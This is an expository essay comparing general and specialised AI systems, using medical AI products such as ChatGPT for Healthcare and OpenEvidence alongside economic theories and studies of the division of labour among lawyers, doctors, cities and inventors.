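# General and Specialised AI Systems: Which Gains More as Capabilities Grow

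## What is being compared, and what it would mean for generality to win

AI systems differ in breadth. A general model is trained on broad data and meant for many kinds of task. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, draft letters, write software and answer questions about law or medicine. A specialised model is trained, or trained further, to do well in a single field, firm or task. A narrow engine, such as a chess program, does only one kind of task. General models have improved very quickly, and so have many narrower systems. Whether general models will keep gaining on the rest as AI improves is an open question, and the answer may depend on the task and on what "gaining" means.

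Hospitals already face this question in practice. When OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of its general chatbot for hospital staff, it listed Cedars-Sinai, a large medical centre in Los Angeles, among the first users. Four months later Cedars-Sinai also gave its clinicians OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool built only for medicine (Becker's Hospital Review, *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*). OpenEvidence works inside the patient's electronic record and links published studies to that patient's medications, allergies and earlier procedures.

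So Cedars-Sinai adopted both. Individual doctors do much the same. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the physician Adam Rodman, who looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by a team with members at NYU Langone Health in New York, ranked general models above the clinical tools. OpenEvidence has still announced a deal to put its tool inside NYU Langone's patient records. A hospital can believe that one tool gives better answers and adopt another because it is free, cites its sources, or sits inside software that the doctors already have open.

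### How a model is made and used

Engineers build general models by deep learning. A model has a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which set how strongly its parts influence one another. During training, the model produces an output, such as a guess at the next word of a text. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous number of examples. Developers begin with pretraining, which uses the broadest data they can find. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers use worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers to make it follow instructions and reason better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions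 of dollars. It also attributes earlier gains largely to making models bigger, and a growing part of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used.

That price is a large part of why many specialised models begin as general ones. A firm takes an existing model, called the base model, and trains it further on narrower material, which changes its weights. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs far less than training a new model from scratch. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes organisations in health care and law that hold confidential data the makers of large models lack, but that cannot afford to build such models themselves. Their options depend partly on how much access they have to existing models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The weights of a closed model stay with its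 maker, and customers use it through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests), though some makers will fine-tune a closed model for a fee.

Running a finished model on a task is called inference, and its cost recurs with every use. Vendors usually charge by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word, so a task costs the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. The total can surprise buyers because many models produce long intermediate reasoning that users pay for but never see. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) estimates that one complex query to Claude Opus 4.6, at $25 per million output tokens, could cost several dollars in reasoning alone, which implies more than 100,000 hidden tokens. In Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, OpenAI's president,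 Greg Brockman, says buyers should therefore compare the price per task.

The difference between general and narrow AI is one of degree. Most people would call a protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold 3 narrow, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt models of that type to related jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact.

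### Specialised models, specialised products and segmented markets

People call an AI system specialised when its weights differ from those of a general model, when only the software around the model differs, or when a seller merely markets it to a particular group of customers. These three meanings are easy to confuse.

MedGemma is specialised in its weights, because Google made it by training its general Gemma models further on medical material. OpenEvidence says its models are also specialised through training, using only medical journals and medical data, and that a "conductor" model sends each question to the most relevant sub-specialist model.

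ChatGPT for Healthcare is a specialised product built on a general model. At launch it ran on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI also sold to outside developers. The hospital-specific parts are mostly additions around the model: a search over medical papers with citations, links to the hospital's own policies, templates for discharge summaries, audit logs, and a contract covering patient data under American privacy law. Some of these additions change the model's input, but none change its weights.

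Still, the software around a model can matter a good deal. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports OpenAI's own measurements, in which GPT-5.4 did better on a test of clinical conversations inside the company's workspace for clinicians than without it. Comparing a medical product with a general model on its own therefore partly measures the workspace. The general model is also somewhat specialised, since more than 260 physicians reviewed over 600,000 outputs from OpenAI's models over two years, and the company used their judgements in training.

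Market segmentation is the division of customers into groups served with different products, prices or terms. A supplier can do this using the same model for every group. OpenAI, for example, supplies general models to four groups of health care customers on different terms. *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes how it offers the same abilities, operating other software by clicking and typing, to hospitals through ChatGPT for Healthcare, to individual doctors through ChatGPT for Clinicians, and to developers through its API. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for patients that connects to their medical records and Apple Health.

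Some products that appear to compete with general models run on them. Abridge and Ambience, whose software listens to consultations and writes up the notes, use OpenAI's API. General products can also draw on specialised ones. UpToDate Expert AI, a reference tool for doctors, is now available as a plugin inside ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*. A market with dozens of medical AI products may therefore contain few medical models, so counting products is a poor way to judge which kind of model is gaining.

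### Three tests of outpacing

"Outpacing" could mean passing one of three tests. The quality test is whether the best general model does a task better than the best specialised one, regardless of cost. The cost test is whether the general model does the task better for the same money. The spending test is whether buyers spend a growing share of their money on general models.

Quality and cost can favour different systems. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with results for 38 language models, general models consistently beat medical ones, but the medical models did well for their size. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports, for example, that MedGemma 27B, a medical model with 27 billion weights, answered 84.7% of 3,076 medical questions correctly and finished ahead of two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. Smaller models are usually cheaper to run, though size is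 only a rough guide to inference cost. A hospital that wants the best available answer to a hard case may therefore be right to buy a general model, while one that wants a million decent answers a month, on its own machines, may be right to buy a medical one.

Spending is a less direct measure of quality, because buyers also pay for legal cover, familiarity and convenience. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, blinded raters at several centres preferred the answers of ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general system, to those of the medical systems. But one of the medical systems, Prof. Valmed, is certified in Europe as a medical device, and a hospital might reasonably pay for that certification because it opens the way to direct use in clinical decisions.

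Free products make the spending test harder to apply. OpenEvidence charges doctors nothing and earns its money from advertising, and its version for hospitals is also free, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a rise from 355 active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, as counted by researchers using the company's data. Hardly any of that growth would show up in hospital budgets. Usage is a better measure here, though it also needs careful reading. OpenEvidence (2026) publicised a study in which doctors who were free to consult anything used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots together in 19.8%, but more than half of the responses involved neither. Spending is also hard to assign when a specialised product runs on a general model, because part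 of what customers pay goes to the general model's maker and could count for either side.

On any of these tests, the size of a lead doesn't show whether it is growing or shrinking. OpenEvidence's Darwin model answered all 660 questions correctly on MedQA, a test in the style of the American medical licensing exam, while three general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%, according to company results reported in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. If all four models were given the same 660 questions, Darwin's lead is between two and six questions. General models came out ahead in the earlier result of Vishwanath and colleagues, but the two results together don't establish that the specialist is pulling ahead, because the testers were different, one of them was the specialist's own maker, and both sides had released new models in between. Every system is also so close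 to the ceiling that MedQA could not show a widening gap even if there were one. A fair measurement of the trend would compare the current best system of each kind, at two or more dates, on tasks that neither has mastered.

### A value-per-dollar ratio

The cost test can be put as a ratio. For a given task, let V be what a finished piece of work is worth to the buyer, and C the full cost of getting it: inference, the staff time spent on checking, and a share of the cost of building or fine-tuning the system. With s for the specialised system and g for the general one,

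R = (V_s ÷ C_s) ÷ (V_g ÷ C_g).

When R is above 1, the specialist gives more value per dollar. Suppose a hospital wants to sort referral letters. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Specialised: value ÷ cost per letter | General: value ÷ cost per letter | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $12 ÷ $2 = 6 | $16 ÷ $4 = 4 | 1.5 |
| The general model's cost halves | $12 ÷ $2 = 6 | $16 ÷ $2 = 8 | 0.75 |
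| The specialist's cost then halves too | $12 ÷ $1 = 12 | $16 ÷ $2 = 8 | 1.5 |

A falling R means that general models are improving faster than specialists on that task, even if R is still above 1 and the specialist is still the better buy. A rising R means the reverse. If R stays flat, both are improving at the same proportional rate, and the specialist keeps its relative position however fast general models advance. This can happen because many specialists start from a general base model, so a better or cheaper base can raise both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

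The ratio has limits. In the first row, the specialist provides more value per dollar, but the general model leaves the hospital $12 better off per letter, compared with $10 for the specialist. The hospital should use the specialist if its budget is tight and the supply of letters is unlimited, and the general model if the number of letters is fixed and it has enough money. When the work is worth far more than the computing, as in a difficult diagnosis, quality will tend to matter more than cost. V is also hard to estimate because test scores do not convert neatly into money. Going from 98% to 99% correct halves the errors, which might be worth a lot or nothing. For a free product, C has to include the provider's running costs, or the ratio is meaningless.

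The general side of the ratio can change suddenly. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which the company says matches its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). If the two models use similar numbers of tokens and inference makes up most of the cost, switching from Astra to Terra cuts R on such tasks to about a tenth of its former value, unless the specialist also improves. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of hard programming jobs, Terra solves 50.3% against Astra's 57.7%, and OpenAI still recommends its more expensive models for the most complex code. R therefore has a separate value for each task, and an average across all tasks would not be very useful.

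### Why the answer matters

Whether general or specialised systems gain more will partly determine how concentrated the AI industry becomes. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find that large general models have significant economies of scale (each unit of output costs less as output grows) and economies of scope (it is cheaper to produce several things together than separately). They expect that both may push the market towards fewer firms, and discuss how this could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power if AI becomes much more capable. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists forces that make entry easier, including falling inference costs, smaller models, open weights and rented computing, though firms still depend on advanced chips and very large cloud companies. Even if specialised models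 win, the industry could remain concentrated. If thousands of them are built on three or four base models, customers will see variety, but the makers of those base models may keep much of the leverage.

The answer also bears on whether advanced AI will consist of a few broad agents, each able to attempt almost any job, or of many bounded services. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue for building the strongest available specialists and combining them into larger systems when a task needs it. It is presumably easier to specify what a bounded service is for, and to check that it does only that, than to do the same for an agent that can operate any software a person can. But the separate services then have to work together. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's co-founder, imagines an AI neurologist and an AI dermatologist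 conferring over a patient, and says in Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026) that getting such sub-specialists to collaborate on a real case is the hard part of the technical work.

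## Why people specialise: the economic theory

Human specialists also have to combine their work, and economists have long asked how finely people should divide a job when combining the parts takes time and effort. Their theories are about workers, but one result is directly relevant to general and specialised AI. Under some assumptions, an advance in general knowledge widens specialists' lead over generalists.

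### Practice, fixed costs and the size of the market

In *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes a small pin factory. Ten men shared about eighteen operations, such as drawing the wire, cutting it and grinding the top to take the head. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought a man working alone could not have made twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. He attributed the gain to greater dexterity, to the time saved by not switching between jobs, and to machines, which people are more likely to invent when their whole attention is on one task.

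The comparison overstates the gain from dividing labour, because Smith's lone worker has no training in the trade. His figures for nails are more useful. A smith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day. One who sometimes made them could make 800 to 1,000, while boys who had done no other work could make more than 2,300. Full-time nail-makers therefore still made two to three times as many nails a day as a competent part-timer.

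Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. In *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, he imagines a full-time nailer in the remote Scottish Highlands. Making 1,000 nails a day for 300 days, the nailer would produce 300,000 a year but fail to sell even one day's output. So a Highland farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family. Cheap transport allows more specialisation by joining markets together, and Smith thought this was why industries first subdivided along coasts and navigable rivers.

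Demand also matters because, as Rosen (1983) emphasised in *Specialization and Human Capital*, acquiring a skill is a fixed cost, so the skill pays more the more its owner uses it. Suppose two business partners need both welding and bookkeeping, and each skill takes 500 hours to learn. If both partners learn both skills, they spend 2,000 hours learning. If each learns one, they spend 1,000 and can still do the same work between them. This saving does not require either partner to have special talent or to improve with practice. But there must be enough demand for welding to keep the welder busy.

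### Becker and Murphy's model

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) argues that the cost of combining specialists limits specialisation more often than lack of demand does. In a large city, many people offer the same speciality, so lack of demand cannot usually be what stops them from specialising further. A city's paediatricians, for example, could divide childhood diseases among themselves, but mostly they don't. Parents often do not know what is wrong with their child, and they would have to visit several paediatricians if each treated a single disease. Doctors do specialise in diseases that take extensive knowledge to detect and treat, such as childhood cancer.

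Becker and Murphy also apply their argument to the pin factory. England had several such factories. If a larger scale allowed a finer division of labour, they could have gained by merging, but perhaps the cost of combining them exceeded the gain. Becker and Murphy concede that the factories may instead have made different qualities of pin or served separate local markets, and that many such examples can be interpreted either way. Their examples make the argument plausible but do not measure how often each limit binds.

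The model has one product that requires a very large number of tasks. Every task is necessary, and total output equals the output on the task with the lowest output. This is a strong assumption, though the authors say that weaker ones give similar results. All workers start out identical. A team of n workers divides the tasks equally, so each worker does 1/n of them. The team can be a single firm or a chain of firms that buy from one another.

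Each worker has a fixed amount of time and splits it between learning a task and doing it. Output per hour on a task is proportional to H^γ × (learning time)^θ, where H is general knowledge, γ is how strongly general knowledge raises the productivity of learning, and θ is how strongly extra learning time raises output per hour.

Now double the team. Each worker has half as many tasks and therefore twice as much time for each one. She can double both her learning time and her working time. The extra working time doubles her output on each task, and the extra learning multiplies it by a further 2^θ. Since the team also has twice as many people to share the output, output per member rises by 2^θ. In general,

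B = A·H^γ·n^θ,

where B is output per member before coordination costs and A collects the constants, including the level of technology.

Without coordination costs, everybody in the market should join one team, and only the number of people available would limit specialisation. This is Smith's conclusion, which is a special case of the model. Becker and Murphy add a coordination cost per member, C(n), which rises with team size because people have more reason to shirk when they receive a smaller share of the output, any one of many necessary specialists can hold up the others to demand better terms, and messages go astray. Net output per member is B − C, and the best team size, n*, is where the gain from one more specialist equals the extra coordination cost. If the market has fewer than n* people, its size limits specialisation, as Smith concluded.

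Workers can also save on coordination by learning more than one field. When a second field requires little training, one person with both skills can replace two people who would have to talk to each other. Becker and Murphy note that joint training is more common in law and economics than in health economics, and attribute this to the much larger investment that a medical degree requires.

### A worked example

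The numbers here are invented. Let θ = 0.5 and A·H^γ = 10, so that B = 10√n. Suppose each extra member adds 0.5 to every member's coordination cost, so that C = 0.5n. The gain from one more specialist is then 5/√n. At n = 25 the gain is 1, twice the added cost, so the team should keep growing. At n = 100 the gain has fallen to 0.5, which equals the added cost, so growth should stop.

| Situation | Best team size n* | Output per member | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
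|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Coordination cost halves | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| A·H^γ doubles | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| A·H^γ and coordination cost both double | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Either halving the cost of coordination or doubling A·H^γ raises the best team size to 400 members, each with a quarter as many tasks as before. The two changes affect output differently. If A·H^γ doubles, a team that stayed at 100 members would produce a net 150 per member, and dividing the work more finely among 400 would add another 50 per member.

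The size of the response depends on the chosen exponents. If coordination costs are λn^β, where λ sets their level and β how fast they rise with team size, the best team size is

n* = (θ·A·H^γ ÷ βλ)^(1/(β−θ)).

The table uses β = 1. If coordination costs rose with the square of the team size instead (β = 2), doubling A·H^γ would still enlarge the team, but only by a factor of about 1.6. If β were no larger than θ, coordination costs would never catch up with the gains in a large team, and only market size would limit the team.

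### Why general knowledge can favour specialists

In the same example, a jack-of-all-trades, a "team" of one, initially produces a net 9.5, while each member of the specialist team produces 50, about five times as much. When A·H^γ doubles, the generalist becomes twice as good at everything and produces 19.5, but the specialists reorganise and produce 200 each, more than ten times as much.

This happens because general knowledge makes each hour of specific learning more productive, and specialists put more hours of learning into each task. A biologist who understands chemistry learns more from a year spent studying one enzyme. Becker and Murphy use the result to explain why specialisation has grown as countries have become richer. One of their examples is the share of American doctors who specialise, which rose from at most 15% in the nineteenth century to more than 75%. They also note that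 American doctors are much more specialised than those in Canada and Western Europe. Knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, since all these doctors presumably draw on much the same medical science.

Specialisation in turn raises the return on general knowledge. In the worked example, a 1% rise in A·H^γ adds 0.1 to the output of someone working alone, but 1 to the output of each member of a team of 100. Becker and Murphy think γ is probably below 1, because one person can absorb only so much. A team can use far more knowledge than any of its members, which partly offsets this limit. If γ is above 0.5 in the example, growth in knowledge and output accelerates, while below 0.5 it eventually stops.

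### What the result depends on

The crucial assumption is that general knowledge and specific skill are complements, meaning that more of one raises the return to the other. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that they assume this, and that they need it to explain why specialisation grows with knowledge. They chose the assumption partly to fit the historical record, so that record is weak evidence for it.

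Other assumptions give different results. Suppose general knowledge adds the same amount to everyone's output, however specialised they are, so that B = 10√n + 30. Everyone is better off, but n* stays at 100 because the gain from one more specialist is unchanged. If general knowledge instead replaces some of what workers used to learn through specialised practice, B might become 60 + 5√n. The best team then shrinks from 100 to 25 because most of the specialities are no longer needed, but everyone still gains, as net output per member rises from 50 to 72.5.

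*A Model of the Babbage Firm* suggests how this last case could come about. In the model, specialists spend resources reasoning about questions near a focal point, and so build up tacit knowledge there. Generalists search existing knowledge and interpolate between the points people have written down, which sometimes gives wrong answers. As people write more down, the gaps presumably shrink and interpolation becomes more reliable, so generalists can take over questions that used to need a specialist. General knowledge of this kind would substitute for specific skill instead of making it more productive.

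Becker and Murphy's specialists also have the same general knowledge as everyone else. If an advance reached only the generalists, it would narrow the gap. This condition is important for AI because a firm that fine-tunes a base model and keeps it for three years does not benefit from newer base models unless it rebuilds its system.

The model also leaves out any effect of knowledge on the cost of coordination. If knowledge makes it easier for people to explain their work to others, specialisation grows faster. If it produces more jargon and more connections between tasks, specialisation may not grow at all, as in the last row of the table.

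Finally, workers gain from specialising only because their time is limited. A worker who could study every task fully without taking time from the others would gain nothing by giving some up.

### When the need to adapt makes jobs broader

By the end of the twentieth century, many firms were moving towards broader jobs and more teamwork, even though markets had widened and communication had become cheaper. On Smith's account and on Becker and Murphy's, those changes should have made jobs narrower. In *Adaptive Organizations*, Dessein and Santos (2006) set out to explain this by modelling where coordination problems come from, which Becker and Murphy had left open.

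In Dessein and Santos's model, each task has a main action that should suit local conditions, which only the person doing the task can observe. The task's other actions should fit what the people on the other tasks are doing. Dessein and Santos cite an account of camera design at Kodak, where separate groups improved their own parts without telling each other and found at the end that the parts did not fit together.

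An organisation can avoid this by making everyone keep to a plan. Narrow jobs are then safe, but nobody acts on what they notice. Or it can let people adapt and give each of them several connected tasks, so that fewer changes have to pass from one person to another. Let m be the number of tasks, t the number that each worker does, φ the importance of adapting, b the importance of fit between tasks, and p the probability that a message between workers gets through. The fraction of a local surprise that a worker should act on is then

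φ ÷ [φ + b(m − t)(1 − p)].

With 12 tasks, φ = b = 1 and no working communication (p = 0), a worker with one task should respond to only a twelfth of what she sees. The fraction rises to a seventh with six tasks and to 1 with all twelve. Broadening the job halfway therefore achieves little, and most of the benefit comes from adding the last few tasks. Unless the drawbacks of breadth grow steeply enough to offset this, organisations will tend to be either rigid and specialised or flexible and broad, and a small change in conditions can switch them from one type to the other.

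Dessein and Santos find that jobs should become broader when local conditions vary more or when adapting to them matters more. Better communication can make jobs either narrower or broader. It makes specialists easier to coordinate, but it also makes it worthwhile to let workers adapt, which creates more to coordinate. In one of their numerical examples, jobs broaden as communication improves from a very poor level, and narrow again only once it is nearly perfect.

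Dessein and Santos also disagree with Becker and Murphy about closely connected tasks. In Becker and Murphy's model, higher coordination costs always reduce specialisation. But assembly-line workers are extremely specialised, even though their tasks have to fit together exactly. Dessein and Santos explain that the employer scripts every movement in advance, so the workers have little left to communicate.

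The two theories also differ on skill. In *The Demand for Coordination*, an earlier version of their work, Dessein and Santos (2003) treat skill as the ability to observe and process information relevant to a task. This kind of skill goes with broader jobs, because capable people waste their ability when they have to follow a script. For Becker and Murphy, knowledge makes learning a narrow task more productive, so it goes with narrower jobs. Most real advances probably have some of both effects. If so, growing knowledge should favour specialists most where the work is predictable and easy to hand over, and favour breadth where each case brings surprises that affect several tasks at once. In a hospital, reading one type of scan is closer to the first kind of work, and looking after an elderly patient with five illnesses is closer to the second.

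### Comparative advantage

People often explain specialisation by comparative advantage instead, the idea that each producer should concentrate on whatever it gives up least to make. The classic example is from David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make some cloth, and would need 120 to make the wine that it imports in exchange. Portugal needs 80 men to make the wine and would need 90 to make the cloth. Portugal needs less labour for both products, but trade still benefits both countries. England gets the wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets the cloth for the labour of 80 instead of 90.

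Ricardo begins with producers who already differ, either in climate or in what he calls "artificial advantages". In the theories of Becker and Murphy and of Rosen, people gain from specialising even when they all start out the same. Smith similarly argues, in *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, that the difference between a philosopher and a street porter comes mostly from their occupations rather than from nature. An observer can't easily tell initial differences from acquired ones, because a person who has practised surgery for twenty years has a comparative advantage in surgery whatever the original reason for choosing it.

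Comparative advantage can leave work for a producer who is worse at everything, but only while the better producer has limited capacity. Ricardo wrote that if English capital and labour could move freely to Portugal, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would benefit from making both the wine and the cloth there. He thought that investors' attachment to their own country and their fear of losing control of their money abroad prevented this. Comparative advantage therefore may not protect a weaker specialist if customers can get as much as they want from a better generalist at a low enough price.

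The cost of handovers between producers can also make the best assignment of work depart from comparative advantage. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps that people do by hand, do with help from AI, or leave to AI in unbroken chains. Firms weigh gains from specialisation against coordination costs, much as in Becker and Murphy's model. A person may have a comparative advantage in a step in the middle of a chain, but giving her that step means handing the work to her and then back to the AI. If the handovers cost more than her advantage is worth, the AI should do that step as well.

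## What studies of workers and firms show, and what carries over to software

Economists have tested parts of these theories against records of lawyers, doctors, inventors and cities. People specialise more in larger markets, and they have specialised more as knowledge has grown. The reasons are harder to establish, and they matter for AI because some apply only to people.

### Lawyers

Garicano and Hubbard estimate in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets* that 71% of lawyers had a single main field. They used confidential answers to a 1992 US government survey that asked law offices how many of their lawyers worked mainly in each of 13 fields, such as tax, insurance or criminal law. Their full sample covers about half of the country's private lawyers.

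Big cities have both more legal work than small towns and different kinds of it, and some businesses move there because they need lawyers with unusual expertise. Garicano and Hubbard therefore concentrated on small, isolated markets. Lubbock, Texas, for example, has about twice the employment of Abilene, and they reasoned that it may simply have twice the demand for the same legal services. Across such counties, after adjusting for differences in local industry, the share of lawyers who specialise is 9.5 percentage points higher where employment is twice as large. It is about 27 points higher in a county with 90,000 employees than in one with 12,000.

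These comparisons are between places at a single date, so they can't show that a particular lawyer would narrow her practice if her town grew. Lawyers who already want to specialise may choose larger towns. A difference in clients is a less likely explanation, because the share of revenue from individuals rather than businesses hardly varied with county size once Garicano and Hubbard controlled for local industry.

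Garicano and Hubbard also studied how specialists group into firms. About half of the extra specialisation in larger markets was between firms, with lawyers in different fields working for different firms. But corporate, banking and tax lawyers mostly stayed together in broad firms, while many insurance and injury lawyers worked in firms that did nothing else. Garicano and Hubbard think referrals may explain this. A company planning a merger often can't tell whether it has a tax problem or a regulatory one, so a lawyer has to pass the work to the right colleague, and she loses less by doing so if they share revenue. Someone fighting an insurance claim already knows what kind of lawyer to look for. The pattern fits this explanation quite well, though the survey had no direct information on referrals.

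### Doctors

The share of American doctors who specialise rose over a long period. Becker and Murphy attribute this largely to growing knowledge, but incomes, cities and hospitals grew over the same period, so the rise is weak evidence of what caused it.

Differences between places are more informative about market size. Baumgardner (1988), in *Physicians' Services and the Division of Labor across Local Markets*, found that doctors specialised more where local demand for medical care was higher. Even doctors with the same speciality differed systematically in the range of procedures they performed, so counting specialists misses some of the division of labour. *How Have Location Patterns of Physicians Affected the Availability of Medical Services?* follows 17 types of doctor from 1970 to 1979. As the total number of doctors grew, smaller communities increasingly gained their own specialists,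 presumably because larger communities had begun to fill up with them.

But specialists may attract patients to a town as well as follow them there. To separate these effects, Dingel, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Market Size and Trade in Medical Services*, used differences in demand that arise from the make-up of the local population. They found that greater local demand raises the quality of care and draws in patients from elsewhere. In Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, a fifth of care by value or volume crosses regional boundaries. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, as long as the make-up of the population affects quality only through demand.

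Market size cannot explain every division of medical work. American general doctors used to treat their own patients in both the clinic and the hospital, but many now hand hospital care over to "hospitalists", who work only in hospitals. Meltzer and Chung, in *Coordination, Switching Costs, and the Division of Labor in General Medicine*, explain this as a trade-off. A doctor who covers both settings has to keep switching between them, while two doctors have to coordinate the patient's care. They report that their data strongly support this model.

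### Cities and job titles

Findings from one profession may not hold for the whole economy. But there is no standard list of the tasks that all workers do, so economists who study many professions at once usually have to rely on occupations or job titles.

Duranton and Jayet (2011) compared French cities in *Is the Division of Labour Limited by the Extent of the Market?* They argue that a firm cannot hire a full-time local specialist for only a tenth of the time, so generalists do the occasional jobs in a small town, and specialists take them over as the town grows. Rare occupations should then make up a larger share of employment in big cities. A 2004 draft of the study tests this on more than four million workers in 360 urban areas, comparing people within the same industry. On average, the rarest quarter of occupations has a 70% larger share of employment in Paris than in the smallest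 cities.

But a rare job isn't always a narrow one. Glass-blowers are among the rarest workers in the French data, yet one may make a whole vase. *Town and City Jobs* avoids this problem by using German data on what people do at work. Workers in large cities concentrate more on their core tasks, and do fewer subsidiary ones, than people with the same job in small cities. Neither study randomly assigned workers to cities, so neither can show how much of the difference comes from the city and how much from who moves there.

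In *Revisiting Adam Smith and the Division of Labor*, Carollo, Cohen and Huang (2025) counted the distinct job titles that Americans gave to census-takers, which rose from about 800 in 1860 to more than 6,000 in 1940. Counties with larger populations had many more titles, though a larger population will produce more titles even if nobody's job is narrower. To check whether more titles meant narrower jobs, they compared the titles with official job descriptions, which tended to be shorter in industries with more titles.

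Carollo and colleagues also tested whether new technology leads to finer specialisation. Specialised workers might produce more inventions, so they used only the part of each industry's patenting that earlier breakthroughs could predict. On this measure, 1% more patents over a decade goes with 0.35% more job titles. This supports Becker and Murphy's claim that knowledge increases specialisation, although some new titles must reflect new machines. Industries with 1% more titles also had about 0.2% higher value added per worker, but this is a correlation, and more productive industries may be able to afford more kinds of worker.

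*Division of Labor and Productivity Advantage of Cities* is one of the few studies to estimate the size of the gain. It treats the gradual arrival of broadband in Brazilian cities as a change in the cost of dividing work, and estimates that the division of labour accounts for only 15% of larger cities' productivity advantage. Half of that 15% arises because different kinds of firm locate in larger cities. The estimate depends on the study's economic model as well as on the broadband data.

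### Inventors and the burden of knowledge

Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that scientific progress forces people to specialise, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can either study for longer or learn a narrower field, and those who learn a narrower field have to work in teams. For example, Intel engineers Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip.

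Jones looked for these responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 areas of technology he examined. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he counted how often inventors who worked alone changed fields between one patent and the next. The chance of a change fell by about 6% per decade.

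Jones also compared fields. He measured how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this count was higher, teams were larger and lone inventors changed fields less, but age at first invention was almost the same in every field, at about 29. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that required many more years of study without higher pay, so inventors in fields with more knowledge behind them learn a narrower part of the subject instead.

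Cheaper communication could also have enlarged the teams, and firms may have changed whom they list as inventors. The ages are less reliable than the rest because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and these were not a random sample. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, used a cleaner test. The fall of the Iron Curtain released a large body of Soviet mathematics to the West. Teams of mathematicians then grew most in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest, as Jones's theory predicts. Politics determined when the new knowledge arrived, so the growth of teams cannot have caused it.

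### When breadth pays

The same event provides some of the best evidence on when generalists do better. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. Specialists were those who had published in only one of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics before the collapse. Generalists were the 10% of mathematicians with the most varied work, and someone whose papers were split evenly between two subfields just qualified. The study compared how each group's output changed in the subfields that the Soviet work affected most ("faster" below) and in the rest ("slower").

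| Change in output after the collapse | Number of papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slower subfields | −8% | −22% |
| Specialists relative to generalists, faster subfields | +26% | +43% |
| Generalists in faster subfields relative to those in slower ones | −23% | −37% |
| Specialists in faster subfields relative to those in slower ones | +5% (not statistically significant) | +16% |

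The second row combines two of the study's estimates, and the other rows are taken directly from the study. Generalists did better where the field moved slowly. Teodoridis and colleagues suggest that specialists in such a field gradually use up the promising combinations of its existing ideas, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. When new results arrive quickly, specialists can absorb them sooner, and generalists struggle to keep up with several subjects. Specialists in the faster subfields also gained collaborators, so part of the generalists' loss may have come from competition for collaborators.

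The case for a causal effect is fairly strong. The two groups' output began to diverge only after the Soviet collapse. The results also hold among mathematicians in Japan, where there was no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition from new arrivals is an unlikely explanation. But the study covers a single burst of knowledge in a subject that needs almost no equipment, and its generalists would look like specialists to anyone outside mathematics. It also does not directly test Becker and Murphy's prediction that general knowledge favours specialists, because much of the knowledge that arrived concerned particular subfields.

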